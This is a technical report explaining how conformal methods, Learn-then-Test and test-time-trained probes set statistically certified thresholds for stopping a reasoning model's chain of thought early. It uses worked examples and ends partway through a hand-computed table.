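# Calibrating language models on each input at test time: conformal risk guarantees under distribution shift

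## What conformal methods promise and why reasoning models use them

Conformal methods are statistical procedures that turn a model's confidence scores into decisions with a known limit on the error rate. They don't depend on how the model works inside and need only a sample of cases with known answers to set a threshold. Statisticians developed them for ordinary prediction tasks such as classifying images. Since 2025, several research groups have applied them to reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These groups use conformal methods to decide when the model can stop writing its trace.

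The motive is cost. Whoever runs a reasoning model pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) of the trace, and the model often has its answer long before the trace ends. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Two people's ages stand in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old the elder will be in ten years. The elder is 99 now, so the answer is 109. The model wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning. Dong and colleagues cut copies of the trace at several points and asked for a provisional answer at each:

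| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model had the right answer at 512 tokens and only confirmed it in the second half of the trace. Stopping at 256 tokens would have returned the wrong answer, 112. A rule that stops as soon as two consecutive answers agree would also have returned a wrong answer, the elder's present age, at 128 tokens.

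How much of a typical reasoning trace is surplus depends on how it is measured. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) covers six open models on four groups of benchmarks, with 16 sampled traces per question. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after measured accuracy had peaked. Dong and colleagues cite a lower figure for mathematics, where the provisional answer typically stops changing after about 60% of the steps, which leaves about 40% as surplus. By either measure, stopping early would save many tokens if one can tell during the trace that the answer is ready.

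The obvious signals for when to stop reasoning are the model's confidence in its provisional answer and the agreement of successive answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested both retrospectively on complete traces from five models on five benchmarks. Stopping at the first answer with a confidence score above 0.95 gave a wrong answer 44% of the time, and stopping at three identical answers in a row gave one 64% of the time. Those figures include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy both at the stopping point and at the end of the trace. A rule that stops after three agreeing, confident answers was triggered on 1,477 of 1,500 traces and was right in 50.5% of them, while the finished traces for the same problems were right in 90.7%. Agreement does track correctness at the end of a trace, but a stopping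 rule acts on the first agreement, which can come earlier.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that further reasoning can overturn a correct answer, at rates of up to 20.59%, so stopping later is not always safer. Which stopping signal works also depends heavily on the subject. On tests of factual knowledge, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4% when it answered directly, but only 46.5% and 45.9% with two published stopping methods, which also used more tokens.

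Model confidence is still useful. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their actual accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. A high correlation means that accuracy rises with confidence, but the stated confidence can still be too high or too low, and the models tended to be overconfident on some tasks, including logical reasoning. Conformal methods suit this situation because they use the model's confidence to rank answers and then set the threshold from data.

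Conformal methods also let the operator choose a number that is easier to interpret. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformal Thinking* that the threshold needed for a given error rate varies widely between stopping signals, so a cut-off such as 0.95 does not correspond to a fixed error rate. Their method lets the operator set the highest acceptable error rate, the risk target δ, and derives the threshold from it.

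### Calibration and exchangeability

Calibration can mean a property of a model or a procedure. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right. The procedure is setting a threshold on held-out cases with known answers, called the calibration set. A model can be fairly well calibrated in the first sense and still offer no guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy in Meta's early model LLaMA-13B was 1% to 7%, depending on the subject, but that in most subjects the gap was considerably larger at particular confidence levels.

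The procedure assumes exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what remains. A stream of questions that grows harder over the year is not exchangeable, because a question's position carries information about its difficulty.

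Conformal guarantees follow from one consequence of exchangeability. Suppose each case receives a numerical score and, for simplicity, no two scores are equal. If we sort the scores of n calibration cases and one new case, the new case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, whatever the distribution of the scores.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used conformal method, split conformal prediction, uses separate data for fitting the model and for calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it for a classifier that outputs a probability for each possible label.

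1. Give each calibration case the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score marks a bad miss.
2. Choose an error level α, for example 0.1, and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores.
3. For a new input, collect every label whose score is at most q, that is, every label with probability of at least 1 − q. This collection is the prediction set.

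The set contains the correct label exactly when the new case's score is at most q, meaning it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Exchangeability makes the probability of this k/(n + 1), which the choice of k puts between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label.

In an invented example, a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, and 19 questions are used for calibration. For α = 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold q is the second-largest calibration score. If the two largest scores are 0.82 and 0.91, then q = 0.82, and the prediction set includes every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the model gives A 0.55, B 0.25, C 0.15 and D 0.05 on a new question, the set is {A, B}. On an easier question with 0.93 on A, the set is {A}. If the model is nearly undecided, at 0.30, 0.27,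 0.23 and 0.20, the set contains all four options, so it must include the right answer but doesn't narrow the choice. With only eight calibration questions, k would be 9, which is more than the number of scores, so the threshold would be infinite and every set would contain all four options.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's quality. If the scores were pure noise, the sets would contain random labels, just enough of them to reach the required coverage. Better models generally produce smaller sets, and two methods with equal coverage differ mainly in set size.

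Kumar and colleagues observed this pattern on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They randomly split each subject's questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. Average coverage met the 90% target in every subject. The sets were large for formal logic and college chemistry, where the model was often wrong, and small for marketing. The model also tended to answer correctly on questions with small sets, so set size can flag the answers that a person should check.

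### Average and per-input guarantees

The 1 − α guarantee is an average over all the inputs that might arrive. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for A and never for B, coverage is exactly 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which forecasts of how far a drug will lower blood pressure can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

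Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each input, but Barber and colleagues explain why data alone cannot provide this. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration set contains practically no exact matches for a given input, so without further assumptions nobody can rule out that this input behaves differently from its neighbours. Any method that guarantees coverage at every such input must give intervals of infinite expected length almost everywhere.

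Weakening the requirement helps little. Suppose the doctor asks for 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. Intervals with 99.5% average coverage would achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its patients. But these intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The doctor can still name a few groups in advance and calibrate within each, if there are enough labelled cases from every group.

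The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A different sample of calibration questions would give a different threshold and therefore a different coverage rate. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. An operator has only one calibration set and cannot tell whether its coverage is above or below the target.

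### Prediction sets and stopping rules

A user of a reasoning model usually wants one answer, and a set of candidates does not determine when the model should stop. Recent work therefore applies the same statistical approach to a stopping rule. A function scores each step of the trace, and the model stops at the first step whose score reaches a threshold and returns its current answer. Several groups choose the threshold with Learn-then-Test, which tests on held-out data whether a rule's error rate is below δ.

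Coverage and set size measure how well a prediction set works. For a stopping rule, the corresponding measures are the error rate and the savings, which are the share of reasoning steps or tokens that the rule avoids. Both methods have a trivial version that never fails, but a set that contains every option gives the user no information, and a rule that never stops early saves nothing. An error rate therefore means little without the set size or savings achieved with it.

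A model can answer wrongly even when it finishes reasoning, so Dong and colleagues count a question as lost only if the full-budget answer, given after uninterrupted reasoning, is right and the early answer is wrong. Stopping the ages problem at 256 tokens would count as a loss. Under this definition, a 5% risk target also limits the drop in accuracy to five percentage points. These numbers don't measure the quality of the written reasoning, which matters to anyone who intends to read it. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, truncated reasoning behind correct answers scored lower as a justification than the full trace in 63 of 64 comparisons.

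*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this type called ORCA, which produces a stopping rule instead of prediction sets. The scores come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states (its internal activations) and that ORCA keeps adjusting while the model reasons. A better version of ORCA uses less computation at the same risk target, just as a better conformal classifier returns smaller sets at the same coverage. The guarantee is again an average over prompts, so it limits the share of problems on which stopping goes wrong but does not apply to any individual problem.

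### What can change between calibration and use

These guarantees assume that the cases encountered in use are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A systematic difference between the two is called distribution shift. Three kinds of change matter for reasoning models, and their effects differ.

Zhou and colleagues point out that reasoning patterns vary with the position in a long trace. Setting up an equation, for instance, reads differently from checking a result, but a probe with fixed weights treats every position alike. This does not in itself break the guarantee, because the exchangeable units are whole problems, each with its complete trace, and the calibration traces pass through similar stages. But if the probe's scores are unreliable at some stages, only a cautious threshold keeps the error rate below δ, so the model stops later and saves less computation.

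Prompt populations also change. An operator may calibrate on competition mathematics and then receive questions in graduate chemistry, in which case the guarantee itself can fail. Kumar and colleagues measured this effect for prediction sets. When they set the threshold on high-school computer science and applied it to business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%, below the 90% target. Coverage deviated less between related subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

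The third change is to the model's settings, and it can happen even when users keep asking the same questions. The operator may raise the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, or alter the cap on trace length. The new traces are then generated by a different process from the calibration traces. Dong and colleagues therefore limit their certification to an unchanged workload and unchanged generation settings. Zhou and colleagues also require the search procedure, the stopping logic and the way the probe updates itself to stay the same. If any of these change, they advise calibrating again or weighting the old calibration cases to correct for the difference.

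## Stopping with a fixed probe and a certified threshold

ORCA extends *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trained a probe for each of three open reasoning models and kept the probe's weights fixed while the model reasoned. *Thought calibration* used Learn-then-Test to choose the score at which the reasoning stops. ORCA keeps its way of dividing traces, two of its label types and its statistical test, but changes the probe.

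Wu and colleagues picture reasoning as a growing graph, in which each node is a thought and arrows lead from a thought to whatever follows from it. At every step the model either adds a node or revisits old ones, for example by rechecking or rephrasing a result. Once the graph stops growing, further tokens add no new ideas. Nobody can observe the graph directly, so the probe estimates from the model's hidden states whether the graph has stopped growing.

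### From hidden states to a stopping score

The method turns a trace into a stopping decision in six steps.

1. **Divide the trace.** The steps are sections between blank lines that also contain "wait" or "but", words with which reasoning models often begin to check or revise what they have written.
2. **Average the hidden states.** The model's last layer produces one vector per token, with 5,120 numbers in the case of Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors of single tokens vary a lot, so the method takes their mean over the step.
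3. **Reduce the vector to 256 numbers.** Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the step vectors differ most, and the method keeps the position along the first 256 of them.
4. **Apply the linear probe.** The probe multiplies each of the 256 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1.
5. **Smooth the score.** The method averages the probabilities over a window of 10 steps.
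6. **Compare it with the threshold.** The reasoning ends at the first step where the smoothed score reaches the threshold λ.

Smoothing makes the rule steadier but slower. A single new score can move a ten-step average by at most 0.1, so one stray high value rarely triggers a stop. But if the raw scores jumped from 0 to 1 when the model found the answer, the average would not reach a threshold of 0.8 until the eighth score of 1.

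One published example shows why raw scores need smoothing. The problem is to find the remainder when the 1,994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000, and the trace has 48 steps. The correct answer, 63, first appears in step 38, where the raw score rises from 0.342 to 0.717. The next two steps cast doubt on the result, and the score falls to 0.646 and then 0.479. In step 41 the reasoning returns to 63, and the score rises to 0.985.

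A linear probe can work only if the hidden states carry the relevant information in a simple form. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that they do, since a lightweight probe on those states could predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. The models themselves used this information poorly.

Wu and colleagues measured how well probes carry over to new problems using the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive step above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). For the version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the linear probe for correctness scored 0.936 on the training problems and 0.788 on the calibration problems. A small transformer, which can use all the steps so far, scored higher on the training problems (0.994) but lower on the calibration problems (0.760). Larger probes helped in some other cases, but with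 only 500 training problems they mostly learned details that did not recur in new problems, so the group chose the linear probe.

### Supervised and consistency labels

Training the probe requires labels for whether stopping at each of many intermediate steps would have been acceptable. To get them, Wu and colleagues cut traces at different lengths, closed the reasoning and asked the model for its answer. A second model, Qwen3-32B, graded each answer in two ways. The supervised label is 1 if the answer is correct, which requires a known solution. The consistency label is 1 if the answer matches the full-budget answer, which requires only that the model finish its reasoning once.

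Dong and colleagues use a third label for their stopping rule. It is 1 unless stopping would make the model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. The table compares all three labels on the ages problem from the previous section, whose correct answer is 109. The outcomes are invented except in the first two rows.

| Early answer | Full-budget answer | Supervised | Consistency | Safe to stop |
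|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 109 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 112 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 109 | 112 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 112 | 112 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The labels differ most on problems that the model cannot solve. Supervised labels mark no step on these problems as a good place to stop, so the guarantee can be impossible to meet. If the model gets 30% of the problems wrong even with its full budget, no threshold can bring the share of wrong answers below 10%. Consistency labels avoid this difficulty because the answer at the end of a full trace always matches itself.

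Consistency labels, however, give a weaker guarantee. Limiting disagreement with the full-budget answer to δ again limits the drop in accuracy to δ, but the full-budget answers may themselves be poor. Stopping at a right answer also counts as an error if more reasoning would have changed it to a wrong one, as in the third row.

Wu and colleagues also tried a variant closer to the picture of the graph. It combines two probes, one for whether a step contains an attempted answer and one for whether it adds anything new. Steps that contain an attempted answer but add nothing new score high.

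### Learn-then-Test

A trained probe gives a different stopping rule for each threshold λ. The risk of each rule, r(λ), is the probability that it makes an error on a new problem. Choosing the lowest threshold whose error rate on the calibration problems is below δ is too optimistic, because some of the many thresholds will have a calibration error rate below their true risk by chance, and this method tends to select them.

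*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) replaces this search with a series of hypothesis tests. For a stopping rule, the procedure works as follows.

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, fix a list of thresholds λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λₘ, from the most cautious to the most aggressive.
2. For each threshold λⱼ, state the null hypothesis that the rule is unsafe, r(λⱼ) ≥ δ.
3. Run the rule on n calibration problems, count its errors kⱼ, and compute the p-value pⱼ = P(Binom(n, δ) ≤ kⱼ). This is the probability of seeing kⱼ errors or fewer if every problem had an independent chance δ of going wrong.
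4. If pⱼ ≤ ε, reject the null hypothesis, which certifies λⱼ, and go on to the next threshold. At the first pⱼ > ε, stop testing and use the last certified threshold, λ\*.

The result is the guarantee P(r(λ\*) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε, where the probability is over the draw of the calibration problems. Here δ limits how often the rule may fail on new problems, and ε limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a rule that fails more often than that. Zhou and colleagues also separate the two. The p-value printed in *Thought calibration* uses ε for both, so a reader who applied it literally would accept a larger chance of failed certification whenever they accepted a higher error rate.

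In an invented example with 1,000 calibration problems, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the tests might come out like this:

| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 21 | 40 | 66 | 83 | 97 |
| p-value | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.40 |
| Certified | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The procedure selects a threshold of 0.80. At 0.75, the observed error rate was 9.7%, which is below the target, but a rule with a true risk of 10% would do at least that well in two out of five calibration sets.

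The fixed order allows every test to use the full ε. Because testing stops at the first failure, the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true risk is δ or more, only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold on the list. The chance of that is at most ε. Without a fixed order, one could apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides ε by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each would have to pass at 0.0005, and with 1,000 calibration problems the largest passing count would drop from 84 errors to 69.

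Angelopoulos and colleagues do not require the risk to rise steadily as the threshold falls. This suits reasoning models, which can do worse when stopped later. If the risk is irregular, the certificate remains valid, but the savings can shrink because testing ends at the first failure and never reaches a good threshold further down the list.

The appropriate p-value depends on the form of the loss. The binomial p-value is exact when each problem counts as either an error or a success. Wu and colleagues define the loss as the gap between the probe's probability and the label, so a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.2 on a consistent answer and 0.8 on an inconsistent one. For fractional losses like these, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more conservative p-value. Zhou and colleagues avoid fractional losses by scoring each calibration problem as 0 or 1.

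The test depends only on the stopping rule's errors, so it can certify many kinds of rule, including a probe that changes during the trace. Earlier, *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) used Learn-then-Test to certify three thresholds together. A model wrote several complete responses, for example reports on a chest X-ray. One threshold rejected low-quality responses, another rejected near-duplicates, and a third ended the sampling once the collected set seemed good enough. The certification ensured that the set contained at least one acceptable response with the chosen probability. Wu and colleagues found this scheme unsuitable for stopping a trace in progress, because it relies on an outside check of each response.

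### How many errors may pass

The size of the calibration set limits how strong the evidence for a threshold can be. With 50 calibration problems, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, suppose the true risk were exactly 10%. The probability of no errors would be 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, and the probability of exactly one would be 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.029. A threshold with one error therefore has p ≈ 0.034, which is below ε, so it passes. The probability of exactly two errors is about 0.078, so a threshold with two errors has p ≈ 0.112 and fails. Certifying a risk of 10% with 50 problems therefore requires an observed error rate of at most 2%.

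With 1,000 problems, 84 errors pass (p ≈ 0.049) and 85 fail (p ≈ 0.061), so the observed error rate can now be as high as 8.4%. The next table gives the largest number of errors that passes at ε = 0.05, with the error rate in brackets.

| Calibration problems | 50 | 100 | 200 | 450 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 1 (2.0%) | 4 (4.0%) | 12 (6.0%) | 34 (7.6%) | 84 (8.4%) |
| δ = 0.05 | none | 1 (1.0%) | 4 (2.0%) | 14 (3.1%) | 38 (3.8%) |

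At a risk target of δ = 0.05, a set of 50 calibration problems cannot certify any rule, because even a rule that makes no errors has p = 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, which is above the 0.05 cutoff. Certification requires at least 59 problems, since 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, and with exactly 59 the rule must make no errors. For δ = 0.1, the minimum is 29.

If no threshold passes, the procedure returns nothing, and the operator needs a fallback. Dong and colleagues then let the model finish its reasoning, which by their definition loses no question.

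A small calibration set therefore reduces the savings but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues measured this with ORCA's probe at δ = 0.1. With 50 calibration problems, the certified rule saved 12.5% of the reasoning steps and made errors on 2.4% of the test problems. The savings rose to 39.6% with 100 calibration problems and 47.5% with 1,000.

### Savings with the static probe

Wu and colleagues developed their probes on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions with traces written by DeepSeek-R1. They used 500 questions for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. The three models were QwQ-32B and two models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output, one based on Qwen with 32 billion parameters and one based on Llama with 70 billion. For comparison, they cut all traces at the same length, a static token budget.

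In the version presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, Wu and colleagues report that their probes cut thinking tokens by up to 60% on problems from the same collection and up to 20% on other benchmarks, while preserving accuracy. On the s1K test questions, the probes more than halved the thinking tokens of all three models with little effect on accuracy.

The group applied the Qwen probes, unchanged and with thresholds from s1K, to three other benchmarks. AIME 2024 is a high-school mathematics competition with whole-number answers, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science, and MATH-500 contains competition problems of varying difficulty. The probes were more efficient than the static token budget on AIME and GPQA, and equally efficient on MATH-500. Accuracy on AIME even rose slightly, perhaps because stopping early removed distracting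 thoughts.

The supervised probe was overconfident, with error rates above the chosen level on both s1K and the other benchmarks. The consistency probe stayed within that level on s1K and generally did so on the other benchmarks, which the guarantee does not cover. It also saved more compute there than the supervised probe, even though it had no access to correct answers. On GPQA it mainly shortened long traces and traces where the model was not going to find the answer anyway, whereas a static token budget sets the same limit for solvable and unsolvable problems.

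These error rates on s1K rest on little data. On 50 test problems, a rule with a true risk of 10% will make between one and nine errors in about 97% of samples, so its measured error rate could easily be 2% or 18%. The group also ran each experiment only once, and the figures of 60% and 20% are the best points on their curves. The results show that a static probe can save a large share of tokens on familiar problems, but they are much weaker evidence that the error rate stays at the level set by the test.

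### Conformal Thinking and the decision to give up

Stopping only when confidence is high saves little compute on problems the model can't solve, because its confidence never gets high enough and it uses its whole budget before answering wrongly. A consistency probe can end such a trace, but the operator can't tell whether the reasoning stopped because the answer was right or because the model was stuck. Conformal Thinking, by Wang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Apple, separates the two cases with two thresholds. The upper one stops the model when it is confident, and the lower one stops it when its confidence isn't rising fast enough.

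The method works with any score computed from a partial trace. Wang and colleagues tested it with the probability of a provisional answer, the entropy of the next token after forcing the reasoning to end (low entropy means that the model strongly favours one continuation), a probe on the hidden states, and the number of tokens used so far.

A constant lower threshold would be of little use, because it would stop the model only if its confidence dropped. The method therefore raises the bar as the model uses up its budget. After ω tokens out of a budget of B, the required confidence is

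λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB))),

where l and u are the lowest and highest values of the bar, c sets how steeply it rises and s sets where in the budget the rise occurs. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the model needs a confidence of only 0.07 to continue after 2,500 tokens. After 5,000 tokens it needs 0.45, and after 7,500 it needs 0.83.

Each threshold has its own loss. At the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. At the lower threshold, the loss is the share of correct answers among the current step and all later steps up to the limit. Suppose the limit is ten steps and the model stops at the lower threshold at step 4, though its answers from step 8 onwards would have been right. Three of the seven answers from step 4 to step 10 are correct, so the loss is 3/7, or about 0.43. If only the last answer had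 been right, the loss would be 1/7.

These definitions affect what a risk target means. The upper loss counts every confident wrong answer, including those to questions the model would have missed anyway, so it is stricter than the definition Dong and colleagues use. The lower loss is more lenient than it looks. If every abandoned problem would have been solved only at the last of seven remaining steps, a risk of 5% would allow the model to give up on 35% of all problems.

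Two further quantities measure wasted effort and are used to choose among settings that meet the risk target. For the upper threshold, wasted effort is the share of the budget that the model uses after first reaching the right answer. For the lower threshold, it is the share used on steps with wrong answers.

To set the thresholds, Wang and colleagues add a safety margin to the observed risk and require the sum to stay below δ. In this report's notation, the margin is √(ln(1/ε) / 2n). It follows from Hoeffding's inequality and, unlike the binomial p-value, is valid for fractional losses, but it makes the test stricter. With 1,000 problems and ε = 0.05, the margin is 0.039, so at δ = 0.1 the observed risk can be at most 6.1%, compared with 8.4% under the binomial test. With 50 problems the margin is 0.173, so no setting can meet a target of 10%.

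This approach needs more assumptions than Learn-then-Test. It assumes that the risk changes in only one direction as a threshold increases. The margin is also valid only for one candidate chosen in advance, but the method searches over many signals and thresholds. Wang and colleagues note that dividing ε by the number of candidates would correct for this search, but they use the uncorrected margin in their experiments and check the realised risk on held-out questions.

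They also set the upper threshold before the lower one, and adding the lower one can undermine the first guarantee. For example, suppose 10 of 100 confident answers are wrong. If the lower threshold stops half of the traces that would have led to right answers and none of the others, 10 of the remaining 55 answers are wrong, so the error rate rises from 10% to 18%. The rate rises only if the lower threshold stops a larger share of the good traces than of the bad ones, which is the opposite of its purpose.

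The main test of risk control used Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems, split at random 40 times into 50 problems for setting the thresholds and the rest for testing. Without the safety margin, the risk exceeded the target in many of the splits, especially for the lower threshold, whose flexible shape overfits small samples. With the margin, the risk stayed below the target. This was expected because the margin is large at this sample size, and it indicates that the method is cautious more than that it is precise.

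To see when giving up helps, Wang and colleagues mixed solvable and unsolvable questions from AIME and GPQA in ratios of 3 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 3. With mostly solvable questions, the upper threshold achieved nearly all the savings by itself. In the other two mixtures, many traces never reached it and ran to the limit. Adding the lower threshold reduced token use at similar accuracy, and most unsolvable questions stopped at that threshold, as intended.

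Choosing the signal from the data also improved efficiency, since no single signal was best at every risk level. On AIME with Qwen3-8B, the method consistently selected the hidden-state probe. This is weak evidence of how well the probe would work on new problems, because it was trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and the evaluation set covers 1983 to 2025.

Distribution shift also affects the two thresholds differently. When Wang and colleagues set them on short traces and tested them on long ones, the upper threshold's risk hardly changed, but the lower threshold's risk was harder to control because its schedule depends on how long reasoning usually takes. In tests across AIME and GPQA, the risk stayed below the target with the safety margin but went well above it without the margin. For future work, they suggest setting the threshold separately for each question through learning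 at test time, citing ORCA as the example.

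## Updating the probe while the model reasons

A static probe applies the same weights to every problem and every stage of a trace, so a single threshold has to work for all of them. ORCA instead adjusts the probe's weights after each reasoning step, using only the trace written so far. Updating a model on the input it is processing, without a label, is called test-time training.

### From rotated images to a confidence score

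*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to image recognition. A network trained on clean photographs does badly on blurred or noisy ones, and a new photograph comes without a label. But rotating the photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and having the network predict the angle gives it a task with a known answer. The network has one branch for recognising objects and one for predicting angles, on top of shared layers. For each test image, the method updates the shared layers with ten gradient steps on the rotation task, classifies the image, and then discards the updates.

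On frames from videos, the updates raised accuracy from 42.4% to 45.2%. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy on aeroplanes, for which the rotation task is less meaningful, did not change. The substitute task helps only if it moves the weights in a direction that also improves performance on the real task, and Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of models.

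*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) moved the idea inside the language model. Some layers of such models read a text token by token and must compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. Here the memory is the weights of a small model, which are updated by a gradient step on each new token so that the small model gets better at reconstructing the token from a partial view of it. These updates within one text are the inner loop, and the weights they change are the fast weights. The outer loop is ordinary training on many texts, which sets all the other weights (the slow weights).

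*Agentic-TTT* (2026) separates this use of fast weights as memory from methods that adapt a language model to one hard problem, such as TTT-Discover. ORCA puts the fast weights in the probe and leaves the language model unchanged, so it fits neither category. Zhou and colleagues keep the two loops but replace the inner loop's reconstruction error, because it has no direct connection with the decision to stop. Their inner loop instead minimises the Brier score, the squared error of a probability. Here it is (s − C)², where s is the probe's confidence score and C is a target between 0 and 1.

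### One pass through the inner loop

The probe starts each problem with the same weights w₀ and bias b₀, which come from the outer loop. It then handles each reasoning step t as follows.

1. Average the hidden states over the step, as for the static probe, but keep all the numbers (5,120 for Qwen2.5-32B) as the feature vector φ.
2. Compute the score s = σ(w·φ + b) with the current weights, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.
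3. If the score has reached the certified threshold λ\*, stop and return the current answer.
4. Otherwise set the target C to 0 and take one gradient step on s², with a learning rate η of 0.01 in the main experiments.
5. Move on to the next step. When the trace ends, reset the weights to w₀ and b₀.

Each step is scored before the probe is updated, so only earlier steps influence the weights used to score it. Updating adds little computation, because the language model has already computed the hidden states and the update needs only a few thousand multiplications. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues also average the scores over ten steps, as Wu and colleagues did for the static probe.

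The reset prevents ORCA's probe from improving from one problem to the next. The 2019 work on images also tested a version that kept its changes from each image to the next, and on corrupted photographs its accuracy was still rising near the end of a stream of 50,000. ORCA resets the probe because the certificate for its threshold requires the same procedure, with the same starting weights, on every problem.

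Updating the probe at test time requires no labels because the target is always 0. Zhou and colleagues use this target to lower the score for the kind of reasoning that the trace has contained so far, so that a departure from it stands out. They explicitly do not infer that an answer is wrong from the fact that the model has not stopped. The model may have had the right answer for several steps before the averaged score reaches the threshold, so reading 0 as "the current answer is wrong" would often be incorrect.

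A false target does not invalidate the certificate, because the calibration problems go through the same updates. If the updates lowered every score in the same way, the certified threshold would also fall and nothing would change. Updating helps only if it lowers scores more on steps where the answer isn't ready than on other steps.

### How an update changes later scores

For the simplest form of the probe, one can work out exactly which steps lose most. Call z = w·φ + b the logit, the number that σ converts into the score. With a target of 0 the loss is s². The slope of σ is s(1 − s), so the loss changes with the logit at a rate of 2s × s(1 − s) = 2s²(1 − s). Multiplying by φ gives the gradient for the weights, and multiplying by 1 gives the gradient for the bias. One step of gradient descent is therefore

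w ← w − 2η s²(1 − s) φ

b ← b − 2η s²(1 − s).

A later step with features φ′ has the logit w·φ′ + b. Inserting the new weights shows that the update has changed it by

Δz′ = −2η s²(1 − s)(φ·φ′ + 1).

The dot product φ·φ′ is large when the two steps have similar hidden states, so the update lowers a later step's score more when that step resembles the one just scored. The 1 comes from the bias and affects all later steps equally. An update can raise a later score only if φ·φ′ is below −1, which requires an angle of more than 90 degrees between the two vectors. If the vectors are long, an angle slightly above 90 degrees is enough.

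The factor s²(1 − s) determines how much a step with score s affects the update. It peaks at 0.148 for a score of two thirds and is 0.009 for a score of 0.1. The updates therefore lower the scores of a trace about 16 times as strongly when its early steps score around 0.67 as when they score around 0.1. This helps when the probe is overconfident on an unfamiliar kind of problem. The updates cannot help when the probe is underconfident, because they barely change low scores and any change makes them lower still.

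Successive updates add up, so at any point in the trace the logit equals the one the starting weights would give, minus a weighted sum of the current step's similarities to all earlier steps. An updated probe is thus equivalent to a fixed formula applied to the whole trace so far. Sun and colleagues proved a related result, that the simplest version of their layer is identical to linear attention, an established way of combining earlier tokens according to their similarity to the current one.

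### Three steps by hand

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first is large while the model works through a calculation, and the second is large when it arrives at a result. The probe starts with weights (0.5, 0.75), which favour results, and a bias of 0. The learning rate is 0.5, which is large enough to make the effect visible.

| Step | Features | Score with fixed weights | Score with updates |
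|---|---|---|---|
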